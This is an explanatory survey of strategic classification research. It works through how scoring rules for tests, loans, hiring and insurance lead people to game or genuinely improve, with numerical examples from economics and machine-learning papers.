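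Getting someone to do several useful things can be harder than getting them to do one. Suppose the teacher wants pupils to practise both reading and arithmetic. An hour of reading practice adds 3 to the reading mark, an hour of arithmetic practice adds 3 to the arithmetic mark, and an hour of memorising leaked answers adds 2 to each. The teacher can induce either reading or arithmetic practice alone by giving its mark most of the weight. She cannot induce a mixture, because pupils can raise both marks as much with 45 minutes of memorising as with an hour split evenly between reading and arithmetic. With many actions, finding the best mixture that a rule can induce is computationally hard in general.

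The theorem also covers only one subject, or a group in which everyone has the same rates. Suppose that two students have ten hours each, and that an hour of studying raises both their test and homework marks by 2. The first student gains 5 an hour on the test by cheating and 2.5 an hour on homework by copying, and the second has these rates reversed. The first will study only if the test counts for between 20% and 40% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60% and 80%, so no linear rule gets both to study. A large bonus for reaching 20 on both marks would get both to study, since either student would need twelve hours to reach it by cheating and copying.

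### Kinds of test preparation

Kleinberg and Raghavan take the distinction between good and bad effort partly from Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed seven categories for how teachers prepare pupils for a test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes testing hope for the first three, which produce real learning, at least up to a point, while cheating produces none.

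*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) looks more closely at the difficult cases, reallocation and coaching. Coaching concentrates on incidental details of the test. For example, four of five questions on scientific notation in New York's seventh-grade tests asked for the largest of four numbers in that notation. A pupil can answer them by picking the largest exponent and then the largest coefficient, without knowing what an exponent or a coefficient is.

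Reallocation moves lessons towards the content that the test emphasises. This is useful if that content matters more, but it inflates scores if it displaces equally important material that is rarely tested. A class that drops statistics for more algebra is still learning real mathematics, but its score rises even if the pupils know no more mathematics overall than they otherwise would, which is gaming by the definition used here. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's criterion, reweighting the existing marks cannot prevent this. An hour of untested statistics adds nothing to any feature, so a pupil could do nothing in that hour and score just as well, and no monotone rule can induce the pupil to study it.

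Koretz's remedy is to make tests less predictable by varying both the content they sample and the form of the questions. In the model, this changes the rates at which effort raises the mark, so that learning statistics begins to raise it and coaching raises it less.

### Raising the average quality of a population

Haghtalab and colleagues consider a population whose members start with different features, and a planner who wants the highest average true quality after everyone has responded. True quality is a weighted sum of features. The planner knows the weights but can observe only some of the features. Each unit of straight-line distance a person moves has a cost $c$, so improving several features together takes less effort than improving them one by one. For instance, a student who reads novels improves her vocabulary, writing and critical analysis at the same time.

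If the reward rises linearly with the score, as an insurance discount might, the planner does best by keeping the true weights on the visible features, dropping the hidden ones, and making the reward as strong as the limits allow. The planner doesn't need to know where people start, because a linear rule gives everyone the same incentive.

A cut-off is harder to design because it moves only the people just below it. If acceptance is worth 1, nobody will move further than $1/c$. The total improvement depends on how closely the rule's weights match the true ones, how many people are within reach of the cut-off, and how far they have to go.

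Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which copying the true weights works badly. Three features count equally towards quality, but the planner can observe only the second and third. People differ only in the third. If they are spread evenly over a range twenty times as long as the furthest anyone will move, a rule that weights both visible features equally gets only about 7% of people to move, by half the maximum distance on average. A rule that ignores the third feature and sets a bar on the second, just within everyone's reach, gets everyone to move the full distance and produces twenty times as much improvement.

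Finding the best cut-off is computationally hard because it requires finding where people are concentrated. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the planner has a tool for finding these concentrations and that the features contain some random noise. Their algorithm then achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible improvement, minus a small error. It looks for a rule with many people in the band just below the cut-off. If at least half of them are in the half of the band farther from the cut-off, those people each move at least half the maximum distance, which gives the quarter. If not, the algorithm raises the cut-off by half the width of the band, so that the people who were close have further to go. The algorithm can work from a sample of past records, and the number of records it needs grows in proportion to the number of visible features.

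Raising a cut-off so that people have to do more increases the social burden, but in these models the change counts as a gain because the distance people move measures how much they improve.

### Causes and correlates

Both models assume that the evaluator already knows which effort raises quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this requires causal knowledge, which an evaluator cannot generally get from past records. In their example, a company that hires programmers notices that good ones contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may simply contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same records, but rewarding contributions improves applicants only if the first is true.

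They define the improvement that a rule induces as the average true quality after people respond, minus the average before. They then prove that any general method for finding rules with positive improvement could also be used to discover causes. Suppose two variables are linked, but we don't know which one affects the other. Call the second one "quality", let people change only the first, and use the method to look for a rule that induces improvement. The method will find one if the first variable causes the second, and will report failure if the causation runs the other way. Repeating this for every linked pair reveals the direction of every link. Records alone usually can't settle those directions, so the method must have drawn on something else, such as an experiment or prior knowledge.

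The proof assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change to the first can improve the second on average. Miller and colleagues argue that attempts to encourage improvement are unlikely to succeed without causal analysis, which they stress is possible. For example, rewarding punctuality at work sounds as if it should raise productivity, but according to one study they cite, it did not.

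A scoring rule can encourage real improvement even if it uses features that don't cause quality. A test mark, for example, is a result of knowledge, and altering the recorded mark teaches the student nothing. But rewarding high marks leads to learning if studying is the student's best way to raise them. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule uses only a feature of this kind and still induces improvement, because people find it easier to change the cause and the result together than the result alone. The evaluator therefore has to know how people will respond to the rule as well as which features cause quality.

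These models can also serve an evaluator who only wants accurate decisions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) keeps accuracy as the aim but lets true quality change with the features, so the evaluator has to predict both how people will respond to the rule and how their responses will affect their true quality.

### Learning the causes from people's responses

An evaluator can publish a rule and observe the results, and two studies from 2020 use this to get around the problem. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, treat each published rule as an experiment. In the first round, the evaluator rewards no features and records the average outcome. In each later round, it rewards one feature and records how much the average outcome changes. With $d$ visible features this takes $d+1$ rounds, which can run at the same time on different groups of people.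 The evaluator then weights each feature in proportion to the change that rewarding it produced. It doesn't need to know how people obtained the feature or what other effects their actions had.

Their example is a car insurer that can observe whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs directly, by one unit each. Buying a car makes people drive two units more defensively, because they want to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle makes them two units less defensive. Rewarding car ownership therefore improves outcomes by 2 for each unit of effort, even though owning a car has no direct effect. Rewarding the licence makes outcomes worse by 1, because the added recklessness outweighs the licence's direct benefit. Minivan drivers are already careful, often because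 they have children, but a customer who buys a minivan for the discount becomes no safer.

The insurer's choice of rule depends on whether it wants to predict accidents, prevent them, or estimate which features directly affect them. Minivans are useful for predicting accidents, car ownership is useful for preventing them, and the licence is the only visible feature with a direct effect. Shavit and colleagues show that these aims can conflict when some causes are hidden. If the evaluator can observe everything that affects the outcome, one set of weights serves all three.

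Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, object that a bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers for the sake of an experiment. Their evaluator instead refits its rule periodically to the latest data. Suppose that in past records both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success at university. If the university gives weight to cars, some families will rent expensive ones for the visit day, so cars will stop predicting success and the next version of the rule will give them less weight. If it gives weight to grades, students will work harder at school and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight.

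The evaluator learns only about features that people change, so ordinary refitting can fail to find the best one. In one example, a unit of effort on the first feature raises true quality by 1, and a unit on the second raises it by 2. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone works on that one. The data then contain no information about the second feature, so a standard method of fitting gives it a weight of zero. Nobody ever works on it, and people keep improving half as much as they could. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving large weights to features that nobody has changed yet, which brings back some of the experimentation they wanted to avoid.

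The method also works only if the changes are real. A student who cheats on an exam raises her mark without learning anything, and if enough students do so, the subject matter will appear irrelevant in the data.

In both approaches, the evaluator learns in ways that leave other people worse off. Families spent money renting cars, and the evaluator learned from this that cars don't matter. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that decisions become much less accurate during the test rounds and recommend their method mainly where outcomes follow quickly, as with short-term loans.

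### Whose costs count, and who decides what is valuable

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the student spends all ten hours under every monotone rule, because she cares only about the score and has no other use for her time. An hour of studying is as burdensome to her as an hour of cheating, so her total burden is the same under every such rule and doesn't affect comparisons between them. This assumption is reasonable for lesson time, which pupils spend in class whatever the test looks like, but much less so for evening private tuition, which takes money and sleep and which families might not buy if the test mattered less.

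Kleinberg and Raghavan note that they could have given effort a cost per unit instead of a budget, since for any such cost some budget leads to the same behaviour. But students who behave the same way can give up different amounts. One who would otherwise have earned money in those ten hours loses more than one who would have been bored. If effort has a cost, the stakes can also affect how long a student works. Doubling every weight may lead her to work longer, whereas it changes nothing in the budget model. The budget model is therefore a good guide to which effort a rule encourages, but not to whether that effort is too much. It leaves out both what the student gives up to study and what she gains from knowing the material.

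Haghtalab and colleagues don't subtract the costs of effort from average true quality, and their own example shows how much this can matter. The rule with twenty times the improvement sets its cut-off at exactly the distance where the effort costs as much as acceptance is worth. Everyone makes the effort and is accepted, but no one has a net gain. Under the rule with equal weights and a cut-off in the middle of the range, half the population would be accepted without effort, and the average net gain would be just over half the value of an acceptance.

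If only effort and improvement count, the demanding rule is still better as long as each person's improvement is worth slightly more than an acceptance. That may well be true of safer driving, which also protects other people on the road. Maximising average quality is defensible when the improvement is clearly worth more than what people give up for it. It is harder to defend when the planner knows little about those sacrifices, or when the benefits go mainly to the evaluator.

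Subtracting costs gives a different formula. If a unit of true quality is worth $v$, the planner would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v\,h(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))\right].$$

Incentives can become too strong once the cost of effort is counted. Shavit and colleagues assume that this cost rises with the square of effort, so a driver who gets a reward of $t$ for car ownership makes an effort of $t$ at a cost of $t^2/2$. Her expected outcome improves by $2t$. The reward is a discount that only moves money from the insurer to the driver, so it does not affect the net gain. If a unit of outcome is worth 1, the net gain is $2t-t^2/2$, which is greatest at $t=2$ and becomes a loss above $t=4$. The outcome alone improves without limit as the reward grows, which is why Shavit and colleagues must cap the size of the weights. Some newer work on learning also includes a cost of improving, such as *Online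 Learning with Improving Agents* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026).

All these models also let the evaluator, or a planner, decide which effort is valuable. Miller and colleagues remark that "good" and "bad" adaptation usually means good or bad for whoever runs the system. Defining value this way does little harm when both sides want the same thing, as when neither the insurer nor the driver wants an accident. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't assume that the two sides share aims, and their theorem also holds for an evaluator with bad ones.

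Even real improvements can be controversial. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who can reduce her risk of heart disease by improving her diet or by taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Both work, but her doctor may prefer to encourage the diet. A patient with two jobs and little time to cook might reasonably choose statins, and a rule that rewarded only the diet would count her choice as the wrong kind of effort.

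In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) instead let an external party, such as a regulator, decide which changes are desirable and how to measure whether groups have equal incentives to make them. The evaluator then decides how much inequality in those incentives to tolerate. In their experiments, equalizing incentives reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features that the external party wanted to encourage.

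A regulator may still overlook how the rule affects the people it scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's argument that if a tool for estimating the risk to children in a family treats the use of food stamps or public housing as a sign of risk, parents have a reason to refuse help their children need.

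## Models in which people choose between gaming and improvement

An applicant who needs a few more points for a loan can often get them by becoming more likely to repay or by merely appearing so, and she chooses whichever is easier for her. The student in the classroom example spends all ten hours under any rule, but this applicant stops once she has enough points and may not start at all. The bank's rule therefore affects who makes an effort as well as what kind of effort they make.

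### Features that can be improved and features that can only be gamed

In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that wants to make many good loans and few bad ones. Taking a money-management course makes a borrower more creditworthy, while moving her spending between credit cards only makes her look more creditworthy. In their linear model, raising a given feature is either always improvement or always gaming, and each extra point on it takes everyone the same effort.

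Suppose the bank awards points for money management and for card use, and that applicants will repay if their total, excluding points gained by gaming, is at least 10. An extra point costs an applicant half the value of a loan for money management and a quarter for card use, so nobody will add more than two points through money management or four through card use.

With a bar of 10, everyone who starts between 6 and 10 points rearranges her cards, and the bank makes a bad loan to each of them. With a bar of 14, only those who started with at least 10 can get a loan. The bank makes no mistakes, and if true quality were fixed, no rule could be more accurate. But an applicant who starts with 8 or 9 points could have become creditworthy by taking the course, and she was willing to take it. She can't reach 14, so she doesn't try, and the bank loses a good customer.

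The bank could instead count money management three times and set the passing score at 20. Spending half the value of a loan on the course then adds three points to an applicant's score, while spending the same amount on card use adds only two, so anyone who responds takes the course. The table compares the two rules for three applicants.

| Money management | Card use | Creditworthy at the start | Equal weights, bar of 14 | Triple weight, bar of 20 |
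|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | No | Rejected | Improves by one point, gets a good loan |
| 7 | 1 | No | Rejected | Gets a bad loan without any effort |
| 1 | 9 | Yes | Games, gets a good loan | Gives up, although she would repay |

The second rule gets the first applicant to improve but misclassifies the other two, because its weights no longer match what predicts repayment. Which rule is better depends on how many applicants resemble each of the three. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with one feature of each kind, the best rule for encouraging improvement changes the weights only until gaming and improvement take the same effort per point of score. They assume that people who are indifferent choose to improve. For any number of features, they can efficiently check whether some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and gets everyone who can improve to do so.

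They also consider an evaluator that chooses which qualifications to accept from a list, as a school does when it decides which tracks lead to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest accepted track, which may or may not make her ready for work. To award as many deserved diplomas as possible and no undeserved ones, the school starts with every track and removes any that some student would complete without becoming ready. It then repeats this with the shorter list.

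Suppose the tracks are a portfolio, an exam and a work placement. Anna would buy her portfolio, so the school drops that track, and she takes the placement and learns the job. Ben would have made his portfolio honestly, but without that track he would cram to pass the exam. The school therefore drops the exam too, and he takes the placement. Clara could have earned her diploma honestly, but only through the exam, so now she cannot get one.

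No other list that rules out undeserved diplomas would have helped Clara, because the procedure helps every student such a list could help. But ruling them out entirely is harsh, since even if a hundred students were in Clara's position, Ben's cramming would keep all of them from getting diplomas. A school that tolerated a few undeserved diplomas might do much better, but Ahmadi and colleagues show that finding its best list is computationally hard.

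### Raising the cut-off when people can do either

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model the result of effort as uncertain. Each person has a single score and can manipulate it, improve, or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise the score by a random amount. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score more, and it makes an unqualified person qualified.

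Suppose manipulation costs 0.2 of the value of acceptance and adds between 0 and 20 points to a person's score, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds between 0 and 40. Within each range, every amount is equally likely. Someone $d$ points below the cut-off then expects a net gain of $0.8-d/20$ from manipulation, as long as $d$ is below 20, and $0.6-d/40$ from improvement. She manipulates if she is within 8 points of the cut-off, improves if she is between 8 and 24 points below it, and otherwise does nothing. If improvement cost 0.7, nobody would choose it, and everyone within 16 points of the cut-off would manipulate.

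Alhanouti and Naghizadeh call these two situations affordable and costly improvement. In an intermediate case, people manipulate if they are very close to the cut-off or far from it, and improve if they are in between. Those closest to the cut-off manipulate in all three cases, because even a small boost will probably get them over it.

When a firm raises the cut-off, these bands move up and include different people. Suppose there are 100 unqualified people with scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, and 200 qualified people with scores spread evenly from 50 to 90. If nobody responded, every cut-off between 50 and 60 would produce the same number of mistakes. The table shows the expected numbers, rounded, for cut-offs of 55 and 65 when improvement takes little enough effort to be worthwhile.

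| | Cut-off 55 | Cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people who manipulate | 40 | 15 |
| Unqualified people who improve | 35 | 80 |
| Qualified people who manipulate | 25 | 40 |
| Qualified people who improve | 0 | 35 |
| Effort by people qualified from the start | 5 | 22 |
| People qualified from the start but rejected | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted people who are still unqualified | 57 | 10 |
| Accepted people who are qualified | 222 | 230 |

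The firm has good reason to prefer the cut-off of 65, because it then accepts far fewer unqualified people and slightly more qualified ones. But people who were qualified from the start spend more than four times as much effort, and more of them are rejected. The stricter rule is therefore harmful when judged by social burden, which measures the effort required of people who were already qualified. It is useful when judged by improvement, because 80 people become qualified instead of 35. Neither measure accounts for the 32 people who improve at the higher cut-off but are still rejected because their scores didn't rise enough.

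When improvement costs 0.7, the stricter rule has no such benefit. Nobody improves whether the cut-off is 55 or 65. The higher cut-off reduces the number of unqualified people who manipulate from 75 to 55, but increases the number of qualified people who do so from 25 to 75.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that expects people to respond to its rule sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't, and so faces less manipulation by unqualified people and more by qualified ones. If improvement doesn't take too much effort, more people in both groups also improve. The proof requires each group's scores to be symmetric around their average and the two groups' scores to overlap only partly. Manipulation must work equally well for everyone, and improvement must work at least as well for qualified people as for others. Even the smallest boost from improvement must lift an average unqualified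 person above the highest unqualified score. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the example violates the last one and still shows nearly the same pattern.

They also simulated borrowers using real distributions of American credit scores. When the firm expected borrowers to respond to its policy, it chose one under which more unqualified people improved, especially in groups with few qualified members. But in groups where most people were unqualified, it set a lower cut-off than it otherwise would have, and qualified people improved less and manipulated less.

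We can infer little about real borrowers from the size of these effects, because the simulation exaggerates how much improvement raises a score. According to the consumer-finance sources behind it, the gain is roughly 45 to 85 points, and ordinary American credit scores run from 300 to 850. But in the simulation, improvement can add 45% to 85% of the entire scale.

In the same simulations, a lower cut-off sometimes discouraged improvement. When a firm had to accept equal shares of two groups, it lowered the cut-off for the group with fewer qualified members. If the firm ignored how people would respond, fewer members of that group improved, because more of them could get in by manipulation or without any effort. A firm that took these responses into account lowered the cut-off less and kept most of the improvement.

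### If past records still hold after people change

The two models above specify which changes are real improvements. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* instead assumes that the relation between features and true quality in past records still holds after people change their features. Under this assumption, if 88% of people who have always scored 70 repay their loans, 88% of those who have just raised their score to 70 will also repay theirs.

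The paper compares a naive rule, which accepts anyone more likely than not to be qualified, with a gaming-proof rule, which raises that cut-off by the most that anyone would be willing to climb. It proves that the gaming-proof rule never makes more mistakes on average than the naive one. Under the naive rule, people who climb stop at the cut-off, where accepting them is right only half the time. Under the gaming-proof rule, these same people stay where they are, and rejecting them is right at least half the time. People who start between the two cut-offs have to climb to the higher one, which makes them more likely to be qualified when the evaluator accepts them.

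Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people will climb up to 20 points to reach a cut-off. The chance of repaying follows an S-shaped curve, with 27% at a score of 40, 50% at 50, 73% at 60 and 88% at 70. With the naive cut-off of 50, 18.1% of decisions are wrong, compared with 10.5% at the gaming-proof cut-off of 70 and 10.2% at the best cut-off, which is about 67. The best cut-off is below 70 because some of the people who can reach 67 but not 70 become good borrowers by climbing.

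The paper claims that the best cut-off on a single feature always lies between the naive and the gaming-proof one, but this requires a further assumption about where people start. Without it, the best cut-off still can't be lower than the naive one, but it can be higher than the gaming-proof one. If nearly everyone in the example started at about 65, a cut-off of 80 would still be within their reach and would leave them better qualified than a cut-off of 70.

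A more serious limitation is the assumption that the relation between people's attributes and outcomes in past records still holds after people respond to the rule. It implies that a family that fills its shelves with unread books improves its children's results as much as the records of families with many books would suggest. The experiments can't test this assumption, because they use the relation estimated beforehand to simulate outcomes after people respond. Their results therefore show how much an evaluator could gain if it were true. On American census data about incomes, a linear rule that ignored how people would respond got 40.6% of simulated outcomes wrong, a gaming-proof rule 19.5%, and a rule trained to expect improvement 6.4%. The last kind of rule did best on four of the five datasets.

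### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* addresses low-effort gaming with a model in which people take tests repeatedly. Each period, a person can move up a level, stay where she is or drop down, and higher levels bring higher rewards. Gaming and improvement raise her score equally, but only improvement adds to the skill she takes into the next period.

Let $c^+$ be the cost of a point of improvement and $c^-$ the cost of a point of gaming. A person retains a share $\gamma$ of her skill from one period to the next, and values a reward next period at a share $\beta$ of the same reward now. She will never improve, whatever the rule, if

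$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+ > c^-.$$

The left side is the net effort that improvement takes, because a point gained today also saves effort tomorrow. If both shares are 0.8, improvement can be worthwhile even if it takes up to 2.8 times as much effort as gaming.

Each level also adds to people's skill, as when a teacher pays more attention to a student who did well on the last test. Suppose the second level requires 10 points of skill and adds 2 points per period. Someone who reaches it by improving loses 2 points per period by forgetting and gains 2 from the level, so she can stay there without further effort. Someone with no skill who reaches it by gaming has to fake 10 points in the first period, 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and so on, as the level gradually raises her skill. Discounted to the present, her gaming over all periods totals about 28 points, compared with 10 points of improvement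 for the first person.

The main result is that an evaluator can lead people to any level by honest effort alone if it spaces the bars so that forgetting and the boost from each level cancel out. The reward for each further level must justify the effort of reaching it, and gaming must not be too easy. In the example, a point of gaming has to take at least 48% as much effort as a point of improvement. This is stricter than the 36% implied by the inequality, because people may otherwise game their way up and let the higher levels build their skills. The levels must also teach something, because otherwise forgetting limits the skill that any sequence of tests can sustain.

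The evaluator must also avoid overestimating how much skill people retain or how patient they are. In simulations with starting scores drawn from American credit data, an evaluator that overestimated retention by 10% set its bars too high, and everyone ended up gaming. Overestimating patience by 30% had the same effect. Underestimating either did almost no harm, so a cautious evaluator should set lower bars.

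### Accuracy, improvement and underestimation

A rule can thus be good for the evaluator and bad for qualified people, or the reverse. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, measure three aims separately. The first is the evaluator's accuracy on people's original features. The second is average improvement, $\mathbb{E}[h(\Delta(x))-h(x)]$, where $h(x)$ is now the chance that someone with features $x$ is qualified. The third is fairness to the subject's actual state:

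$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{f(x)-h(x),\,0\}\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is her chance of acceptance. This is zero if the rule underestimates nobody, and negative otherwise. Xie and Zhang prefer it to the social burden because effort that improves people need not be a burden, and because an evaluator may underestimate people deliberately to make them work harder. The cut-off of 65 in the earlier table has this effect. Everyone with a score above 60 is qualified, but those between 60 and 65 still have to make an effort to get in.

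The third measure is easy to satisfy alone, since a rule that accepts everyone underestimates nobody. It is compatible with accuracy whenever the evaluator can set each person's chance of acceptance equal to her chance of being qualified, so that $f=h$. Improvement is harder to combine with the other two, because people have to understand the rule well enough to move in the right direction. Xie and Zhang assume that people know only how the rule behaves near their own features. Someone who knows only its slope at that point will respond correctly if the rule is a straight line, but may not if it curves.

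In their example, a company hires for a junior post, which both underqualified and overqualified applicants fit badly. An applicant of ability $x$ has fitness $h(x)=4x(1-x)$, which peaks at $x=0.5$, and the company uses this same function as its scoring rule. Every applicant starts at an ability of 0.4, with a fitness of 0.96, and the cost of moving is the square of the distance. The applicants see that the score rises at 0.4, assume it keeps rising at the same rate, and move to 0.8, where their fitness is only 0.64. The rule is perfectly accurate and underestimates nobody, yet it leaves every applicant less suitable. Applicants who knew the whole curve would have stopped at 0.48.

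Xie and Zhang conclude that one rule is guaranteed to achieve all three aims only if the evaluator can use $f=h$ and it is simple enough for people to work out from what they see locally. They assume in their proof that the accurate rule also produces the most improvement, which isn't always true. If each extra point of ability raises the chance of being qualified by half a percentage point, a rule that raises the chance of acceptance by a full percentage point is less accurate but gives people a stronger reason to improve. The guarantee therefore also requires the accurate rule to give the strongest incentive the evaluator can offer. Even then, none of the three measures subtracts the effort people make.

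The aims conflict more on some data than on others. Xie and Zhang trained rules on a weighted sum of all three and compared them with rules trained only for accuracy. On Californian income data, their measure of improvement, which includes a penalty for anyone who gets worse, rose from 0.12 to 0.40 with almost no change in accuracy, but underestimation worsened from −0.16 to −0.21. On artificial data, all three measures rose, although the gain in accuracy was within the variation between runs. As in the linear model with endogenous improvements, the improvement in these tests comes from an estimate of $h$ that the simulation assumes stays valid after people change.

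## Models in which effort gives the evaluator information

A shopper who edits her profile on a clothing site may get recommendations for coats she likes more, although the edits don't make her a better or worse customer. Her effort is useful because she knows something about her taste that the site doesn't. Effort can also reveal information that people would prefer to hide, as long as better-qualified people find the effort easier.

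### When people want a correct answer

In the standard model, subjects want to be accepted whether or not they are qualified. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) allows for other aims and focuses on people who want the evaluator to be right. Its examples are recommendation systems, search engines and online marketplaces, which make predictions as a service to their users.

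Each user has some private information $z$. She uses it to decide how to change her features, but the evaluator doesn't see it when it makes a prediction. Let $y$ be the right answer for her, such as whether she will like a certain coat, and let $\Delta_f(x,z)$ be the features she adopts under rule $f$. Incentives are aligned if the evaluator can choose some rule $f$ such that, for every rule $f'$ it could have chosen,

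$$\Pr\left[f(\Delta_f(x,z))\neq y\right]\;\le\;\Pr\left[f'(x)\neq y\right].$$

The left side is how often $f$ is wrong after people respond to it, and the right side is how often $f'$ would be wrong if nobody changed anything. The inequality means that some rule is at least as accurate on modified features as the best rule is on unmodified ones.

Private knowledge can make the left side much smaller than the right. Suppose each user has a guess about the right answer, and 10% of these guesses are wrong, whatever the user's features. If the site's prediction disagrees with her guess, she edits her profile until it agrees, as long as a right answer is worth more to her than the effort. Say that 60% of users are close enough to the rule's boundary to do this. The site's final predictions for them always match their guesses, so 10% of those predictions are wrong. If the rule is wrong about 5%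 of the other users, it is wrong about 8% of users overall. The best rule for unedited profiles might be wrong about 20%, because it can't use what users know about themselves.

Levanon and Rosenfeld prove the general condition for this model. Let $\Phi$ be the set of features from which a user can afford to change her prediction, and $\varepsilon$ the share of guesses that are wrong. Responses help if

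$$\Pr\left[x\notin\Phi,\ f(x)\neq y\right]+\varepsilon\Pr\left[x\in\Phi\right]\;\le\;\min_{f'}\Pr\left[f'(x)\neq y\right].$$

In the example, this holds as long as no more than 30% of guesses are wrong. Users also gain from the site, because the rule is wrong about only 5% of the people who can't change their prediction, while users' own guesses would be wrong twice as often.

A user can correct a prediction only if she knows which change will do it, so explaining the rule clearly helps both her and the site. Levanon and Rosenfeld illustrate this with a dataset in which 290 people each rated 40 coats. They simulated users who adjusted their profiles so that the rule would have been right about coats they already knew. When each user knew twelve coats, training the rule to expect these adjustments improved accuracy by 5.7% if users fitted their profiles by the same method as the site, and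 by 3.8% if they used a different one. The site therefore gains by telling users which method it uses. However, few real shoppers would work out their best profile as carefully as these simulated users did.

The definition of aligned incentives includes errors but not effort. In the example, users' responses reduce errors by 12 for every hundred users. If 15 of those hundred have to edit their profiles, and each edit takes effort worth 0.9 of a right answer, their total effort is worth 13.5 right answers, which is more than the 12 gained. The definition even covers the earlier example with marks, where a cut-off of 52 makes no mistakes after applicants respond. The qualified applicants who needed extra marks would probably not have considered their incentives aligned with the evaluator's.

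The benefit doesn't carry over to loans or hiring, where the evaluator makes predictions about people rather than for them. An applicant who expects to miss her payments knows what the bank wants to find out, but she still wants the loan. If every user in the example wanted a "yes" regardless of the truth, all of the 60% near the boundary would get one. If "yes" were the wrong answer for half of them, the same rule would misclassify 32% of users. Even a search engine shares the incentives of only some of the people who respond to it. Someone searching wants the most relevant page at the top, but each page owner wants her own page there.

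### Education as a signal

Spence (2001) points out in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* that signals are simple when both sides want accurate information to get across, but the two sides' incentives usually differ in markets where quality is hard to detect. Spence (1973) had already explained in *Job Market Signaling* how applicants who all want the same high wage can still give an employer reliable information.

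In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart when it hires them, so it pays each worker what it expects her to produce. Workers can get an education before they apply. Counting time and strain as well as money, $e$ units of education cost a less able worker $e$ and an able one $e/2$. Education doesn't change what either produces.

Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least $e^*$ of education is able and that nobody else is. It then pays 2 to the first group and 1 to the second. As with any cut-off, workers will choose either exactly $e^*$ or nothing. The employer's belief turns out to be correct if the less able prefer to go without and the able prefer to reach the standard:

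$$1\ge 2-e^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-\frac{e^*}{2}\ge 1.$$

Both conditions hold when $e^*$ is between 1 and 2. At a standard of 1, meeting the standard costs a less able worker 1, the same as the raise, so she gains nothing by meeting it. It costs an able worker 0.5, which leaves her 1.5 of her wage of 2. The employer can now identify every worker's ability correctly, although nobody has become more productive.

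Without signalling, the employer would pay all workers their average output, which is $1+p$ if a share $p$ of them are able. Signalling therefore always hurts the less able, whose wage falls to 1, and it helps the able only if $1+p$ is below 1.5. If more than half of all workers are able, signalling leaves everyone worse off. With 60 able workers in a hundred, everyone could earn 1.6 without any education, but with signalling the able keep 1.5 after paying for education and the others get 1. The hundred workers produce 160 in both cases, but with signalling they spend 30 on education.

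An able worker who skipped her education alone would look less able and earn 1 instead of 1.5. If only 20 workers in a hundred are able, they do gain from signalling, by 0.3 each compared with the average wage of 1.2, while the other 80 lose 0.2 each. The total net loss is 10, the amount the able workers spent on education.

The standard can also be higher than it needs to be. At $e^*=1.9$ the employer learns no more than at 1, but able workers keep only 1.05. Some standards give the employer no information. Suppose again that 60% of workers are able, and that the employer assumes anyone with less than 0.5 of education is less able. Everyone then gets 0.5 of education, because even a less able worker keeps 1.1 after paying for it and would earn only 1 without it. The employer pays everyone the average of 1.6, the same as if nobody had any education. It never finds out that the requirement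 is pointless, because every applicant meets it.

Spence shows that this can produce inequality between groups with identical abilities and costs. An employer that judges each sex by its experience with that sex may come to expect 1.1 of education from an able man and 1.9 from an able woman. Each belief is correct for its group, but the able man nets 1.45 and the equally able woman 1.05. In the models of Milli and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, by contrast, such gaps came from differences in the groups' features or costs.

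A signal separates people only if it is harder for the less qualified to acquire. If education were equally hard for everyone, workers might still all have to get it, but the employer would learn nothing about them from it. The evidence on cover letters after AI made them easy to write concerns the loss of this difference in difficulty. The signal must also be worth acquiring for qualified people. Spence gives the example of home ownership, which lenders can observe, but hardly anyone would buy a house to get a loan because the house costs far more than the loan is worth.

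### When sorting repays its cost

In Spence's example, the employer's knowledge does not change total output, because every worker does the same job either way. Accurate information can therefore be worth less than what people spend to convey it, as the MIT economist David Autor concludes from the model in a lecture note. Spence accepts that sorting can be valuable if it puts people in the right jobs, and says its efficiency depends on the realistic alternatives.

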